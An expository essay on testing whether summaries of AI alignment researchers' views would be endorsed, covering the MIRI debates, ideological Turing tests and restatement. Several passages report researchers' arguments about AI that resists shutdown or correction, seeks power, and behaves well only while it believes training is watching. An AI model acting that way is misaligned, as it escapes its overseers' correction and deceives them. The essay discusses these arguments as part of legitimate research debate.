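# Testing whether a summary of a researcher's views is one the researcher would endorse

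## What it means for a researcher to endorse a summary

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much of its argument takes place in long forum posts, podcasts and chat logs, and many people who follow the field know a researcher's position only through a distillation, which is a shorter, clearer account of someone's ideas, usually written by another person. A researcher endorses such a summary by saying that it states their view correctly. Endorsement doesn't depend on whether the view is right, so a critic who thinks a position absurd can still write a summary that its holder endorses.

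The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations show why readers rely on distillations. Between September and November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, hosted chatroom debates about how hard alignment will be. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that it would be extremely hard. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. MIRI kept the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" so that outsiders could see the arguments with little filtering. Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the logs and posted them on the forum LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

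The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* ran to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count. In the closing discussion, a reader compared the series to a decent-sized novel and asked whether anyone planned to invest in summarising it. Interest continued into 2025, when a MIRI employee, acting privately, made an *AI generated podcast of the 2021 MIRI Conversations*, with a different synthetic voice for each participant.

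Several people summarised parts of the series, and their summaries differ even when they cover the same log. In one log, Ngo explains why he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In MIRI's entry for it, which is a few lines long, Ngo expects narrow AI to become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research and is optimistic about training AI on bounded tasks. The entry lists coordination between the United States and China separately, as a topic that three participants discussed. *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a page on a reader's personal wiki, Issawiki, presents the same coordination as the last step of Ngo's argument. In this version, gradual progress produces convincing cases of misbehaving AI, which lead the two governments to halt AI development outside a joint project. The wiki's writer admitted to "reading between the lines" to find this argument, and was still unsure of having understood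 it.

Some people summarise work they have not read or heard. The person who posted *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a four-hour debate between two AI forecasters, had not listened to the recording and would not vouch for the summary's accuracy.

### Text, belief and wording

Someone who asks whether a summary is accurate may have any of three questions in mind.

Fidelity to the text is agreement between a summary and what the person wrote or said in a given source, which anyone who has the source can check. Fidelity to the belief is agreement between a summary and what the person thinks, whether or not the source states it. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of what the person thinks, such as the person's other writing or the word of colleagues. Whether the person would accept the wording is a separate question, and the answer can depend on a single label, a shift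 of emphasis, or a verb like "believes".

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A researcher named Lind writes in 2023, "Tests before release will not catch a model that hides its abilities." A year later, a newsletter reports, "Lind believes that release testing cannot catch a deceptive model."

- Does the report match the text? Yes, on any ordinary reading of her sentence.
- Does it match her belief? No. She has since seen better tests and now thinks they would catch most such models, but she has published nothing about it.
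- Would she accept the wording? Only after two changes. She wants "wrote in 2023" in place of "believes", and she wants "deceptive" gone, because she keeps that word for models that lie to their users.

If the newsletter had instead reported Lind's current view, she would have endorsed the summary, but a careful reader who followed the link to her post would have concluded that the newsletter had misrepresented her.

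Summarisers are most likely to get a researcher's beliefs wrong when they explain why the researcher talks a certain way. In the discussion that followed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a commenter called Vaniver suggested that the more hopeful participants often produced sentences that were merely "not absurd", whereas Yudkowsky spoke from one complete picture of the future. Christiano replied that he does have a complete picture, which is a broad spread of probabilities over many possible worlds. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed that there was a real difference but said Vaniver's description of it was inaccurate in his own case. If Christiano and Shah are right about themselves, Vaniver misdescribed the thinking behind the participants' words, though nobody disputed the words themselves. Vaniver had noticed a similar habit in Yudkowsky, who he thought often responds to the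 reasoning he imagines behind a statement, which only sometimes matches the speaker's actual reasoning.

### Shah's definition of a summary

Shah has had more practice at this than almost anyone in the field. He founded the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, as a PhD student at Berkeley, to summarize new research each week. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment Newsletter*.

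In a 2021 issue he described how he edits. In a summary, he wrote, he says "things that the authors would agree with". He prints his own beliefs, which the authors may or may not share, in a separate opinion under his name. He usually leaves claims he thinks are wrong out of the summary. If such a claim is central to the article, he keeps it and typically notes his disagreement in the opinion. He often lets authors comment on both parts beforehand, and finds that they are usually happy overall, with a few specific complaints.

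Under this definition, the person summarised judges the summary, but until someone asks them, "would agree" is only the summariser's prediction. The definition also covers only what the summary includes. An author can agree with every sentence of a summary that leaves out something they care about. Shah habitually drops claims he thinks are wrong, so such omissions are most likely where he and the author disagree.

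Shah's summary of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano shows another limit of judging a summary by whether the researchers would endorse it. The two argued over whether AI progress will come smoothly or in jumps, and Shah thought they were mostly talking past each other. In *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), which Robert Miles recorded for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, Shah therefore listed the ideas behind each view separately, five for jumps and four for smooth progress. He said that he believed all nine to some degree and was not sure either man would strongly disagree with any of them. He presumed that they disagreed about other claims that nobody had yet made explicit. Both men might endorse almost everything on the list, but a reader could not tell from it what they were arguing about.

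The person who wrote MIRI's short entries called them "extremely cursory" and hoped that others would write accounts centred on the summariser's own view: what they took away, what they objected to, and which points changed their mind. Endorsement is the wrong test for such a piece, since the researcher has no special authority over someone else's reactions, but it still applies to any sentence that begins "Yudkowsky thinks". Shah's separation of summary from opinion helps readers see which sentences the researcher would have to agree with.

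### Five checks and when they happen

- Before writing, a summariser can take an imitation test, such as the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, by arguing for the view as if they held it while judges try to tell them from real holders.
- During the work, the summariser can use restatement: saying the view back to its holder and asking whether it is right.
- Before publication, the summariser can send the draft to the person summarised for correction, as Shah did with Yudkowsky and Ngo.
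- After publication, the person summarised can endorse the account in public, correct it, or issue a disavowal, a statement that a view attributed to them is not theirs.
- At any of these stages, and also when the person is too busy to answer, someone can ask a language model to predict whether the person would agree.

The checks differ in whom they consult. An imitation test relies on judges, who may never have met the researcher. Restatement, review of a draft and public correction all consult the researcher, so they show whether the researcher accepts the wording and, if the researcher is candid, whether it matches what they believe. A language model that has only the source text can test whether a summary is faithful to that text, but it can only infer what the researcher believes.

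### The people in the documented cases

According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky began his career trying to build a superhuman AI, then began warning about the danger when he saw how hard one would be to control. Ngo wrote a report in which he works through the safety problem from its foundations. He discussed it with the podcast host Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Shah both took part in the MIRI debates and summarised them.

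In another case, from 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published an account of Chris Olah's views on AI safety. Olah is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and studies what happens inside neural networks.

The most heated case began in 2025, when the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Bensinger published a reply describing what he thought MacAskill believed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bensinger that the reply had looked like "a ridiculous straw man". Shlegeris had first suspected some mix of dishonesty and careless rhetoric, but came to think that Bensinger had honestly misread MacAskill. Bensinger later posted their conversation.

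### The terms they argue about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. The debaters disagreed about how far off it was in 2021. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought language models such as GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI.

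A pivotal act is an action that prevents any future AGI system from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of tiny machines that melts every GPU, the type of chip that AI systems run on. He uses it to show how powerful the act must be, and in the same message he denied that he plans to do it. A summariser who reported that Yudkowsky wants to melt the world's GPUs could cite his text but would still misstate his view.

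In these debates, consequentialist planning means choosing actions by forecasting their results, looking for obstacles and searching for ways around them. It has little to do with consequentialism in ethics, the doctrine that outcomes decide whether an act is right. Yudkowsky argues that every pivotal act likely to work needs a powerful non-human process of this sort. Soares explained the danger by comparing a plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors, and so needs ways to refocus and redirect its beam. In this comparison, people who try to shut the system down are like the fog, and people who try to change its direction are like the mirrors, so a planner good enough to hit the target will tend to correct for them too. Soares presented this as "the Eliezer view as I understand it", meaning it is his reading of his colleague's view.

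A misaligned goal is one other than the goal the developers intended the system to have. In Shah's published summary of Yudkowsky's argument, developers select systems for impressive performance, which does not determine what the systems aim at. Surviving and gaining power make most goals easier to reach, so by default the result is catastrophe. That catastrophe is AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from humans, who cannot get it back. People who disagree sharply about how likely takeover is can all call it a serious risk, so a summariser who reports only that someone is "worried about takeover" conveys very little about that person's view.

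According to Shah, Ngo replied with suggestions that included building systems that state a plan without carrying it out, and speeding up alignment research with AI too weak to destroy the world. Yudkowsky answered that a plan nobody understands is dangerous whoever carries it out, and that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research is almost certainly dangerous already.

The Alignment Newsletter Podcast version describes another of Ngo's proposals as building "consequentialist systems with constraints upon their reasoning". "Consequentialist" is Yudkowsky's term, and MIRI's entry for one of the logs records Ngo's doubt that the concept is much use for predicting what powerful AI will do. Ngo saw the sentence in draft and kept the word while asking for changes to other passages, although a reader going by the text alone might expect him to object to it.

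## The ideological Turing test: imitating a view well enough to pass as its holder

The economist Bryan Caplan named the ideological Turing test (ITT) after Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Caplan's version, a person pretending to hold a view takes the machine's place.

### Caplan's proposal

Caplan was answering another economist, Paul Krugman. In an interview, Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because they pay attention, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Ask a conservative what liberals want, he said, and you may hear that they want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Caplan (2011), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, doubted that this was true of academics. Economics students have to learn Krugman's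 outlook, he argued, while liberals learn about libertarianism only if they choose to. He proposed an experiment:

1. Put Caplan, a libertarian, in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have doctorates in social science.
2. Let liberal readers question all six for an hour.
3. Have those readers vote on which of the six isn't really a liberal.
4. Do the same with Krugman and five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting.

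It matters that the voters hold the view being imitated. Liberals judging whether Krugman makes a convincing libertarian would compare him with their own picture of libertarians, which might be the same caricature he was using. A commenter on the original Econlib post expected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives.

Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. The result would only have ranked the two of them, because Caplan set no pass mark. Krugman didn't take the bet, according to Leah Libresco, a blogger who later ran the test herself. Her *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013) describes Caplan's plan as a questionnaire that each man would fill in twice, once honestly and once as the other. Caplan had proposed a live chat, and the questionnaire is close to what Libresco ran.

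When Caplan quoted Krugman in his post, he left out the opening words, "In my experience with these things". An Econlib commenter objected that the omission turned a remark about conservatives Krugman had come across into a claim about all conservatives.

### How many judges it takes

With six candidates, a judge who guesses picks the imitator one time in six. Sixty guessing judges would pick the imitator 10 times on average. The chance that at least k of them do so by luck is

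P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(60, i) × (1/6)^i × (5/6)^(60−i), summed from i = k to i = 60.

This gives 6.5% for 15 or more votes, 3.4% for 16 or more and 0.7% for 18 or more. By the usual 5% standard, detection is convincing only if at least 16 of the 60 judges pick the imitator. A stricter 1% standard requires 18. An imitator can therefore fail the test at the 5% standard despite fooling 44 judges, nearly three quarters of them.

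Ten judges are too few to show much. Guessing alone produces four or more correct votes about 7% of the time, so five of the ten would have to pick the imitator to meet the 5% standard. If each judge spots the imitator one time in three, twice the rate of guessing, they would still fall short of five votes 79% of the time, and the imitator would seem to have passed. Sixty judges with the same skill would fall short of the required 16 votes only 11% of the time.

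Even if none of the ten judges picks the imitator, the evidence is weak. Ten judges guessing at random would all miss about 16% of the time. If each judge had a 26% chance of spotting the imitator, well above the rate for guessing, all ten would still miss about 5% of the time.

These figures assume that the judges vote independently. But voters in one chat room read the same answers, and many of them may rely on the same mistaken cue. If they all decide that a real liberal with an odd sense of humour must be the fake, the imitator passes without showing any skill. Adding voters doesn't solve this problem, so the organiser needs more imitators, different sets of real adherents and new questions.

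### What happened when people tried it

Within days of Caplan's post, several writers tried the exercise in public. Econlib (2011) linked to a piece by the economist Brad DeLong on the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and to one Caplan wrote as a conservative. DeLong and Caplan signed their pieces, so readers knew who was pretending, and one commenter asked whether these were really Turing tests. One reader told Caplan that he had fooled them, while another thought his conservative sounded like a left-leaning, middle-of-the-road American.

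Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, wrote as a liberal, and the physicist Sean Carroll thought he did okay. In *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011), Carroll also reported Somin's admission that his liberal persona sometimes seemed more concerned with disputing libertarianism than with making a positive case. A critic's summary can go wrong in the same way if it covers the points the critic wants to answer and neglects the ones the view's holder cares about.

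In Libresco's blind test, atheists and Christians answered questions both as themselves and as the other side, and readers of her blog rated each entry on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian. Her results for the atheist round, on Patheos, cover 15 entries and 1,133 atheist judges. Christians wrote the three most convincing entries, which 94%, 87% and 80% of the atheist judges rated as atheist or leaning atheist. Libresco, who was then an atheist, came fourth with 71%.

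Two of the six real atheists convinced fewer than half of the judges. On average, the eight Christians convinced slightly more of the judges (61.5%) than the atheists did (56%). The remaining entry came from someone listed as both Christian and atheist. With so many judges, luck in the voting explains very little of these differences, but eight is a small sample of imitators, and their scores ranged from 25% to 94%.

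Libresco later blamed her questions, which she called boring and easy to guess. She also found that judges relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well partly because many atheists assumed that no Christian would like a certain webcomic. Caplan took part as a judge, and wrote in Econlib's *Judge the Religious Turing Test* that he was no more than 80% certain about any answer. He took mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist and long discussions of why God allows evil as a sign of a fake, because he had rarely heard atheists emphasize that argument.

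A blogger called Ozy ran a similar test on social justice politics, in which the best impostor convinced 85% of readers and the runner-up 75%. In *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, the runner-up reports that their honest entry did much worse. Among the entries by real supporters of social justice, it tied for the one readers thought most likely to be fake, perhaps because the runner-up had written it in a hurry.

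Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran a much larger trial in the United States, described in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (2024). They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a randomly assigned party, so about half were pretending. Then 746 other Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, with a bonus for right answers. Readers did no better than chance, even on statements about their own party.

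A statistical model could still tell the fakes from the real statements about 70% of the time, and a later version did better. The writers' predictions of how many readers would believe them were unrelated to how many did. If the same is true of summarisers, a summariser's confidence that a researcher would recognise their own view in a summary is poor evidence that the researcher would.

Writing a hundred words with no follow-up questions is an easy test, and one reader objected that anybody can write "I am a Republican". Mastroianni and his co-authors agree that longer texts or live questions might expose the fakes, but add that real partisans might also look suspicious under questioning. They point to an earlier study by Mike Yeomans, in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

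In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in the UK from opposite sides of disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons for their own side and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know who had written the reasons, then rated how strongly they agreed with each one on a scale from 1 to 7, rather than trying to spot fakes.

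An argument passed the absolute test if people on the imitated side agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative test if they rated it at least as highly as the average rating of that side's own arguments, rounded to the nearest point.

| Writers | Writing as | Passed absolute test | Passed relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
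| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' two scores differ so much because non-vegans gave real non-vegans' arguments an average rating of only 4.49. That set the relative pass mark at 4, the point for "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass with an argument that non-vegans didn't accept.

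Brand and colleagues also edited the arguments before showing them to raters, putting everything into the first person and removing insults. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic. The edited version kept only the belief about magnetism, stated as the speaker's own. The pass rates therefore measure how well people know their opponents' reasons, but not whether they can state them without sneering, and a researcher reading a summary of their own views would probably notice the sneer first. People who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

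None of these trials was about AI risk. A blind test would be harder to run on that subject because the field is small and many people in it would recognise each other's prose. Writers could hide their style, but a Catholic who took part in Libresco's test wrote on Patheos that it was really tough to answer questions about such important subjects without their usual examples and language.

### Whether passing shows understanding

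The economist Noah Smith thinks someone could pass the test without understanding the view. He compares it to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Smith argues that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them.

Smith's example is Austrian economics, a free-market school that starts from the axiom that humans act. If a judge asked why anyone must accept the axiom, Smith could reply that denying it is itself an action. He copied that answer from the website of an Austrian economics institute and says it makes no sense to him. He still thinks there is a decent chance that a judge from the Austrian school would pick him over a real believer who had memorised less.

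Readers replied that school exams have the same weakness, and that teachers deal with it by changing the questions. Judges can do this in Caplan's hour of live questioning, but not with a prepared statement of 100 words. Libresco's second round gives the reply some support. She asked stranger questions, the answers became more varied and surprising, and several of the atheists called each other fakes or simply wrong.

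Smith also calls real ITTs impractical, because they need anonymity, several real adherents and someone independent to vouch for them. The trials show that people can meet these requirements, at least for large groups such as Christians or Republicans. He says that telling an opponent they couldn't pass an ITT is usually a way of insisting that they adopt your terms and premises. A critic can reasonably refuse to adopt them, but a summariser who refuses will find it harder to get an endorsement, since researchers often care a lot about their terms.

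Smith's impostor can produce the right sentences but lacks the kind of understanding that the philosopher Michael Hannon describes in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*. It is called *verstehen*, a German term for understanding what someone does from their own point of view. You set aside your own beliefs and aims, imagine having theirs, and follow the reasoning until the action makes sense. In Hannon's example, to understand why a man voted for Trump, you have to work out what he saw as good about it and recognise it as good from his position, though you don't have to agree with him.

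Hannon recommends Caplan's test as a useful but imperfect heuristic for checking whether someone has understood an opponent in this way. Hannon's version lets a neutral judge decide, which makes the test easier to organise but probably also easier to pass, since a neutral judge may know less about the view than its holders do.

Smith and Hannon can both be right. A pass is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because someone can pass with memorised answers. Some failures are much more informative. A Democrat who says people voted for Trump because they are stupid, to use another of Hannon's examples, plainly hasn't seen the choice as those voters saw it. But real atheists failed Libresco's test too, so a low score alone doesn't prove ignorance.

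Hannon also worries that it is difficult to maintain an empathetic picture of someone's outlook without coming to see it as partly right. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, a forum post, goes much further, claiming that nobody could pass a stricter version of the test without actually agreeing with the view. In this version, the imitator faces long questioning by experts, can't leave out relevant information or make the other side look irrational, and has to answer every argument they would normally use for their own position.

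Some evidence suggests that imitation changes people's minds. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 students argue about divisive policies, some for their own side and some for the other. Part of the group debated in an anonymous chat and the rest only wrote. To win, students had to convince judges that their argument was better and that they weren't pretending.

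Students who wrote for the other side moved 0.91 standard deviations towards it or the middle, and most of that shift remained weeks later. The estimate is rough because only 52 students were in the writing groups. Gamba and colleagues found no reliable sign that the students who convinced the judges changed their minds more than the others.

Even if the claim about the stricter test is true, a critic might still be able to write a summary the researcher would endorse. An imitator has to answer every objection on the spot, including the one they find decisive, whereas a summariser can report how the researcher answers that objection or say that the researcher hasn't.

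### One researcher, one qualified judge

The judges in an ideological Turing test decide whether a text sounds as if a member of a group wrote it. A summary of a researcher's views has to match what one person thinks, including where that person disagrees with their own side, and only the researcher can fully judge whether it does.

DeLong's piece on Nozick sets out Nozick's argument in 14 steps. A commenter on Econlib objected that nine of them consist wholly or partly of claims Nozick doesn't make. Another commenter thought DeLong was only making fun of libertarians. Even if he had been sincere and had convinced a room full of libertarians that he was one of them, that wouldn't have shown that the 14 steps were Nozick's. Nozick had died in 2002, so the only way to check was to read what he wrote.

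Similarly, an imitator might convince a panel of AI risk pessimists by repeating the general case for expecting catastrophe, but the panel's votes wouldn't show whether the imitator had understood Yudkowsky's remark about melting GPUs.

An accurate account of an unusual view can also fail the test. A reader commenting on *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* mentioned a liberal Christian whose honest answers did very poorly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. The reader suspected that contestants do better by describing what a typical member of the group believes. A summariser who did this would leave out the claims that distinguish one researcher from another. Caplan thought that a view is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it, but he warned that this is an imperfect guide, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

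In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025), a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a way to judge how AI systems answer controversial questions. He would show an answer to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective, among others. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. If one answer satisfies 80% of one side and 30% of the other, and a second satisfies 55% of each, Stray would choose the second.

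Stray's question comes much closer to testing endorsement than a vote on who is faking does, because people know they are reading an account of their view and judge it as one. It has a precedent in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors to aim for articles in which all the major participants in a dispute can agree that their views are presented accurately. But people in a heated dispute tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased. Stray thinks that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best possible answer might win only 20% approval from each side. A researcher may reject a summary for the same reason, so a rejection doesn't prove that the summary is wrong.

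An imitation test can target a single person, as another of Libresco's readers suggested. The researcher answers 20 new questions, the summariser answers the same questions in the researcher's voice, and a close colleague tries to pick the real answer from each pair. Guessing would get 10 right on average, and a score of 15 would be convincing evidence that the colleague can tell the difference. Experimenters have run a similar test on a language model that imitated a philosopher.

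The researcher can't judge this test, because they remember which answers they wrote. They can only say whether they would have given the imitator's answers, which turns the exercise into restatement.

### Ngo's harder aim

After the MIRI debates, Ngo suggested going further than sounding like Yudkowsky and inhabiting his worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions and find new explanations for them. Those explanations might reveal clearer cruxes, meaning the specific claims that the disagreement depends on. Ngo wrote that this would be more productive than further debate. He thought their different attitudes towards very abstract ideas, which are hard to pin down, had held the two of them back and would probably do so again.

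An exchange between Yudkowsky and Shah shows why this is harder than passing an ITT. Yudkowsky said that people get hopeful forecasts by freely combining features they want the future to have. He argued that any consistent, reasonable story about the underlying mechanisms will give a less hopeful forecast. Shah answered that he did not understand why that would be true of any such story. He could easily have repeated the claim in an ITT, and judges might well have believed him, even though by his own account he couldn't have rederived it.

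Yudkowsky worried that this insight might come only from a kind of life experience that is very hard to get. Hannon similarly says that people may be unable to imagine being someone whose life has been dramatically different from theirs. If that applies here, Ngo could fail even if he tried hard. Hannon also relays a warning that being unable to make sense of a view is not good evidence that it makes no sense.

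If Ngo found a new argument for one of Yudkowsky's conclusions, it might be closer to a steelman than to a summary, because Yudkowsky hasn't made that argument himself. Writers listed in LessWrong's index *Ideological Turing Tests* disagree about whether critics should normally aim for a steelman or a summary. Two people can also reach the same conclusion through different arguments, as mathematicians do when they find a second proof of a theorem, so Ngo would have to ask Yudkowsky before presenting the argument as Yudkowsky's own reasoning.

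## Restating a view until its holder accepts it

Restatement is the simplest way to consult the person summarised, because it needs no judges and can happen in the middle of a conversation. It has six steps:

1. Listen to the view, and ask about anything unclear without arguing.
2. Say the view back in your own words, including the reasons for it.
3. Ask the holder whether you have it right.
4. Repair whatever they object to.
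5. Repeat the restatement and the question until they accept it.
6. Only then give your own reply.

You need to use your own words because anyone can repeat a sentence they haven't understood.

### Rogers, Rapoport and Dennett

The psychologist Carl Rogers suggested that friends in an argument stop and agree on a rule that each person, before speaking, must restate the last speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (The Marginalian, 2025) recounts that he proposed it in a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, and he also made the case in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and F. J. Roethlisberger, 1991), a reprint of a 1952 Harvard Business Review article. Rogers thought the main obstacle to communication was people's urge to judge a statement before seeing it from the speaker's side. He warned that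 following the rule is extremely difficult, and that anyone who manages it will have to revise what they were going to say. In one of his examples, a union could describe management's position in a way management accepts and still oppose it.

Rogers also proposed a version for disputes too heated for the two sides to restate each other's views, and it is closer to a summariser's job. A neutral third party listens to each side and keeps summarising its view until that side agrees with the description. He imagined an international group doing this for two hostile countries and then distributing both descriptions widely. His evidence came from small groups meeting face to face, and he admitted that nobody knew how to get the same results with larger groups.

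In a commentary printed with the 1991 version, John Gabarro of Harvard Business School described Rogers and Roethlisberger as too optimistic. He wrote that understanding can improve a negotiation but can't resolve a conflict by itself. He added that people speak candidly only if they already somewhat trust the listener, and that an employee may tell a manager only what the manager wants to hear. A junior researcher may likewise tell a famous critic that a summary is fair because that is what the critic wants to hear.

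Anatol Rapoport, who studied games and conflict at the University of Michigan, built on Rogers's rule in his 1960 book *Fights, Games, and Debates*. He called restating each other's positions "role reversal" and credited it to Rogers, although the negotiation expert William Ury traces a similar rule to theologians in medieval Paris. Rapoport added that debaters should look for the circumstances in which the other side's position is valid, and should assume that the other side shares their own strengths and flaws. Psychologists tested role reversal, mostly in the late 1960s and 1970s, and found that its effects depended on the issue and the situation. During the Vietnam War, Rapoport decided that the approach was mostly irrelevant to opposing the war, because he thought a government at war could not communicate this way.

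In 2013, the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned Rapoport's principles into four instructions. A critic should first restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement and mention anything learned from the other person before offering any criticism.

Dennett's first instruction sets a higher standard than Rogers's, but it also tests something slightly different. Rogers asks whether the holder accepts the restatement as accurate. A person might thank you in Dennett's words because you have given them a better argument than their own. If they adopt it, a summary containing it will match what they now believe, but not what they wrote. A summariser who gets this sort of thanks should ask the person whether the restatement is what they meant or an improvement on it.

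The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, used restatement in public debates. A reader's comment on Econlib describes the format, citing a book by the foundation's co-founder Stewart Brand. One debater states a position, and the opponent interviews them about it, which gives the opponent a chance to clear up doubts. The opponent must then restate the position to the first debater's satisfaction. Brand reported that audiences liked these debates. The commenter found few among the foundation's recent events and guessed that debaters were harder to find than audiences.

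### "Your understanding sounds okay"

In November 2021, during the last of the MIRI debates, Shah restated one of Yudkowsky's points, and Yudkowsky accepted the restatement. Half an hour later, Shah thought he had misunderstood the point.

They were discussing an imaginary future language model, which they called GPT-5, that predicted human writing well enough to produce new science. Yudkowsky asked whether such a model would contain a small goal-oriented mind that solves scientific problems the way people do, by building ideas "that serve a goal of prediction". The mind would work backwards from that goal and forwards from the hypotheses it already had.

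Shah checked his understanding with an example in which people want a theory of neural networks that explains past observations and predicts new ones. They work backwards to find hypotheses that would explain a known puzzle, and forwards to decide which measurements to look into. Shah said that if that was what Yudkowsky meant, then yes, the model would be doing something similar. Two minutes later, Yudkowsky replied that this understanding "sounds okay", though he suggested using a field that people understand better.

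The conversation then went wrong in stages:

- Shah asked why human scientists don't try to take over the world in order to do the best possible science, if doing science involves dangerous pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky gave several answers that he himself called dumb, and said the question might need a more precise wording.
- Shah explained that people can pursue prediction as a step towards something else. He therefore expected an argument about AI danger to mention the system's final goal, and Yudkowsky's had not.
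- Yudkowsky described a system with some unrelated final goal. It would predict well for as long as it thought training was still correcting it, and behave differently once it suspected that nobody would check.
- Shah now changed his reading. He decided that "prediction" meant the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting text. Until then he had taken it to mean a step within science, in which someone tries to predict a confusing part of reality.
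- Yudkowsky was puzzled, because science does include that step. He explained that a model can't predict text about science well enough without doing science internally, just as a model that predicts text about multiplication must have learned to multiply.
- Shah took this as confirmation of his new reading. Yudkowsky worried that there was still a misunderstanding, because he was describing "both things at once".
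- Shah went back to Yudkowsky's original sentence and asked which of the two meanings "prediction" had there. Yudkowsky answered that it meant the step within science. Shah changed his reading again and concluded that he had been right in the first place.

Fifty minutes had passed since Shah's restatement. Yudkowsky was right to say "okay", since Shah had understood the sentence. But the restatement didn't test whether Shah understood how the sentence fitted into the rest of the argument, in which training rewards a model for one kind of prediction and the model learns to do another kind internally. Shah's example could not show this because it was about human scientists, who have no training objective, so it contained only one kind of prediction.

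It would have tested more to ask whether a model completing a paper about a planet's orbit is trying to predict the planet's path or the next sentence. On Yudkowsky's account, training rewards the model for predicting the sentence, and the model works out the orbit to get the sentence right. Anyone who expected only one of these answers would have seen the problem immediately.

### Getting more than a yes

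People often say yes to a restatement that is nearly right, out of politeness or because they read their own meaning into it. Suppose a summariser thinks there is a 50% chance that their reading is correct. If the holder would accept a correct restatement 95% of the time and a subtly wrong one 60% of the time, a yes raises the chance to only about 61%. If the summariser instead describes two equally likely readings and asks which is right, and the holder picks correctly 90% of the time, the chosen reading is 90% likely to be correct. These figures are invented, but the second question is more informative because a holder who might say yes to either reading alone has to choose between them. The question should leave room for "both" or "neither", since "both" was part of the answer in Shah's case.

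Shah had more success a few days earlier, when he asked Yudkowsky about his claim that an AI's plan can be dangerous even if people carry it out. Shah took this to mean that any plan powerful enough to build advanced nanotechnology is dangerous, whoever writes it. This had the strange consequence, Shah reasoned, that even a much more intelligent version of himself or Yudkowsky could not write a plan that helped an alien civilisation while remaining corrigible (roughly, open to the aliens' corrections). He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that.

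Soares answered for himself that he would be capable of helping the aliens but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky later gave much the same answer about a species he had invented that eats its own babies. Shah then saw that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who had meant that reading a plan before carrying it out adds no safety when the plan comes from a superintelligence with bad goals, because it would choose a plan that looked convincing to its readers. Yudkowsky had not meant this to apply to plans from a well-motivated source.

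Restating a view tests the summariser's understanding because the summariser uses the restatement to predict what the holder will say about a new case. If the holder rejects the prediction, the summariser has probably misread them, although the holder may instead have been inconsistent. Agreement with the restatement alone would not have revealed either problem.

The holder can also supply tests. Soares wasn't convinced that Shah had understood what MIRI meant by "corrigible", so he offered several "checksums", short claims that Shah could compare with his own understanding. One was that a system which stops accepting corrections once it is old and strong isn't corrigible. Shah replied that he would be very surprised if that claim were misguided, but that another checksum seemed vague to him. Soares could tell much more precisely from these replies how well their understandings matched than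 he could have from a general yes.

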